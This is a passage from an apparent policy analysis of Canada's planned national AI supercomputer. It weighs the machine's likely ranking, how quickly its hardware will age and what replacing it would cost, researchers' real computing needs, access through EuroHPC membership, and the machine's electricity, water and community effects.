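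Canada could therefore plausibly open a top-10 machine in 2028 if it bought a system like LUMI-AI at a similar price, installed it all in one place and had it fully running. Each of those conditions is doubtful. The bid includes a second large machine in British Columbia. ISED's 18-month target requires only partial service, and half of a 700-petaflop machine would score about 350 petaflops, which is already too low for the top 10. A machine built from Nvidia's AI racks would probably miss the top 10 even when fully running.

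Falling short in the supercomputer ranking wouldn't necessarily be a failure. ISED doesn't score bids on rank, and CSC expects LUMI-AI to have ten times LUMI's AI capacity but less than twice its traditional computing capability. A builder that chose chips to climb the ranking could end up with a worse machine for AI researchers. But climate scientists and engineers need high precision, so the MI430X might suit a mixed group of users well. The three sample workloads each bidder had to describe are a better basis for the choice than rank.

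### How quickly the machine will age

*Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) compares early Rubin racks with GB200 racks, the Blackwell version before GB300. Running the AI model DeepSeek R1, the Rubin racks did 5.4 times as much work per megawatt and five times as much per dollar. The test covered one model answering requests, on engineering samples, so it probably overstates the gain for a typical research job. Still, a laboratory that bought GB200s in 2025 could have got far more computing for its money by waiting a year or two.

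How much this will hurt SCIP depends on the pace of improvement after 2028. The next table uses two possible rates for the four and a half years between a fall 2028 opening and March 2033. The slower rate is cautious by recent standards, and the faster one assumes gains every two years that are a little smaller than those in the Rubin test.

| If AI work per dollar | The same money buys, in 2033 | Cost in 2033 of matching the original $623 million machine |
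|---|---|---|
| Doubles every two years | 4.8 times as much | $131 million |
| Quadruples every two years | 23 times as much | $28 million |

The machine will be far behind new ones by the time federal funding ends. Equipment written down evenly over five years would have a book value of about a tenth of its original value, or $62 million, and a buyer might pay much less. By then, the building, the power connection and the trained staff would be worth more to Canada than the chips.

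Replacing the machine's racks with the same number of new ones would cost about $480 million at today's Rubin price. Saving that over five years would take $96 million a year, two and a half times the estimated running costs. The building would also need spare power capacity, because each generation of racks has drawn more power. But at the slower rate in the table, $131 million in 2033 would buy a replacement with the same computing capacity as the original machine, fewer racks and a lower electricity bill.

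Sales to companies could cover some of this. A fifth of the middle-case machine's time is about 5.5 million GPU-hours a year. Selling those hours would bring in less than $17 million at $3 an hour, or $55 million at $10, which is still below the listed rental price of an older chip. Prices will fall as the chips age, though, so the operator should save most of the money in the first two years.

The other way to limit ageing is to buy the chips in stages. ISED asked bidders about phased purchases, which could provide more computing for the same money. Suppose the operator spent 60 percent of the equipment money in 2028 and the rest in 2030, when each dollar bought twice as much computing power. By March 2033, it would have provided about 4 percent more computing in total than if it had bought everything in 2028, and its machine would by then be 40 percent more powerful. If each dollar bought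 four times as much in 2030, the total would be about 50 percent higher than with a single purchase.

But a staged purchase would leave only about 1,900 GPUs for the first two years, too few for the largest jobs or a top-10 ranking. It would also postpone spending that the government has concentrated in 2028–29. ISED's emphasis on speed gives bidders a reason to buy early, even though a later second purchase would probably serve researchers better. The contribution agreement could let the operator carry money forward for that second purchase.

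### Whether researchers need the newest chips

Critics can fairly say that Canada will spend $890 million on a machine that is outclassed from the start by those of companies and other governments. Solstice alone would have about 30 times as many chips, and Bell's planned site would have 120 times the power. Grant said in January that no Canadian machine was large and fast enough to compete globally in building foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other AI products are built on. A 3,200-GPU machine wouldn't change that for the largest models. If Canada's aim is to match the leading AI companies, SCIP's budget is far too small.

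However, most research doesn't need anything near that scale. Projects on Europe's shared supercomputers have received 145 million node-hours since late 2021, according to Wood. (A node is one of the connected computers in a supercomputer, and often holds several GPUs.) That averages about 62,000 node-hours for each of the 2,334 projects, enough to run seven nodes for a year. Some projects used far more, but a typical one would fit easily on a machine much smaller than SCIP's.

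Researchers also keep using old chips when nothing better is available. In Canada's 2025 competition, they requested more than four times the GPU capacity of Narval, the oldest of the five public machines. Requests for each of the newer machines were at most two and a half times its capacity. Some applicants may have chosen Narval because their software already ran there, but its age clearly didn't deter them. A SCIP machine in 2033 could be as useful to a biologist as Narval is now.

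The case for SCIP is therefore strongest for work between those extremes, such as a model of the whole Earth's climate or a medium-sized language model trained on 2,000 GPUs for a month. Fir, with 640 H100s, can't run such a job in a reasonable time. The operator will eventually need new chips as this research becomes more demanding, but it can buy them when Canadian researchers outgrow the original ones and doesn't have to match every new machine abroad.

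### What membership in the European network offers

Canada became the 39th participating state in the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) on October 30, 2026. It will be able to use the network's supercomputers, AI systems and quantum computers, and its scientists can join European research projects on them, according to EuroHPC JU's *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026). It is unclear what Canada will pay or whether it will have a guaranteed share of computing time.

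Canada's share of LUMI-AI could be small. EuroHPC and a consortium of six countries each paid half the machine's cost, so each will get half its computing time. Canada isn't in the consortium, so its researchers would presumably compete for EuroHPC's half. If all 39 states won equal amounts of it, Canada would get 1.3 percent of the machine's total time. Good proposals could win more, but LUMI-AI will primarily serve start-ups and smaller companies.

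EuroHPC officials say demand for AI computing already exceeds capacity (Marchandon, *EU orders AI supercomputer from Bull as demand exceeds capacity*). Canada's membership immediately increases the number of applicants, but it won't add chips to the network until Canada pays for some or connects its own machine.

Canada may also have a chance to invest in larger European facilities. A 2026 European Union regulation allows EuroHPC and participating states to jointly buy computing from "AI gigafactories," which are very large AI data centres. Other members must at least match any extra EU money for these facilities. Canada could in principle contribute and receive computing time in return, but the money would support a data centre in Europe.

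TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026) describes the partnership in its headline as one that "doesn't depend on Washington." Washington doesn't run the machines, but the largest ones use American chips, so an export ban covering both Canada and Europe would affect them as well as the national machine.

Shared machines could still replace the most expensive part of a national one, the capacity Canadians would use only occasionally. JUPITER ranked fifth in the world in November 2026 and is larger than anything SCIP can buy. If a few Canadian groups a year need a run that size, applying for time in Europe makes more sense than building a machine for them in Canada. They could prepare on SCIP's machine and send only the final run abroad, though programs tuned for one chip may need more work on another.

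European machines would be a poor substitute for Canada's other computing needs. A hospital may not be able to send patient records to Germany, and a company may not want to send its designs there. A student who needs 16 GPUs this week can't wait for a European committee to approve the request. Canadian engineers wouldn't learn to run a large machine by logging in to someone else's. Membership therefore weakens the case for a top-10 Canadian machine but not for a mid-sized one.

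### Electricity, water and local effects

When the federal government announced its plans for large AI data centres, Global News' *What are AI data centres?* (2026) reported that many Canadians had objected to new ones because of their environmental and community effects. Those objections are mostly to projects much bigger than SCIP. The middle-case machine would use about 105,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a year, roughly as much as 10,000 homes. That is a noticeable load for a city the size of Kingston, but less than 1 percent of what Bell's Saskatchewan site would use at full power.

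The press doesn't appear to have reported any organized opposition to the Kingston or British Columbia sites, possibly because the partners have published so little about them. Residents can't judge a project's noise, water use or demands on the grid until they know where it will be and how it will be cooled.

Grant told The Queen's Journal that large supercomputers "use water in loops" and "don't consume and throw away water." He is right about the water that circulates in closed pipes to carry heat away from the chips. The heat still has to leave the building, and dry coolers and cooling towers are two common ways to remove it. Dry coolers blow outside air over the pipes and use almost no water, while cooling towers evaporate water but use less electricity in hot weather.

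Evaporating a litre of water removes about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat. A 10-megawatt machine that shed all its heat this way would evaporate nearly 130 million litres a year. Using evaporation only in the three hottest months would reduce that to about 32 million, and using dry coolers would bring it close to zero. Canada's climate makes the drier options practical for most of the year. ISED asked each bidder to estimate the water it would draw and discharge, and publishing the winner's estimate would settle most of the question of how much water the machine would use.

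The heat could also be useful. LUMI-AI will run entirely on renewable electricity and feed its excess heat into the district heating network in Kajaani, Finland, according to CSC. Grant has pointed to similar projects in Germany, where supercomputers provide cheap heat for homes. The Kingston plan includes a system to recapture heat, but someone nearby has to use it. Without a network like Kajaani's, which pipes hot water to buildings, the operator would have to build one or find a large customer next door, such as a greenhouse or a campus.

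Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada also asked bidders to describe any plans for assessing and reducing harm to Indigenous lands, waters and resources, supported by environmental assessments. Where appropriate, bidders also had to explain how Indigenous communities would benefit, for example through jobs and training. Queen's and Simon Fraser don't appear to have said publicly which communities they have consulted. A machine in an existing data centre might have little effect on land or water, but a new building with its own power line could have much more. Early consultation also protects the schedule, since a dispute over a site or a power line could easily take several of the 18 months.
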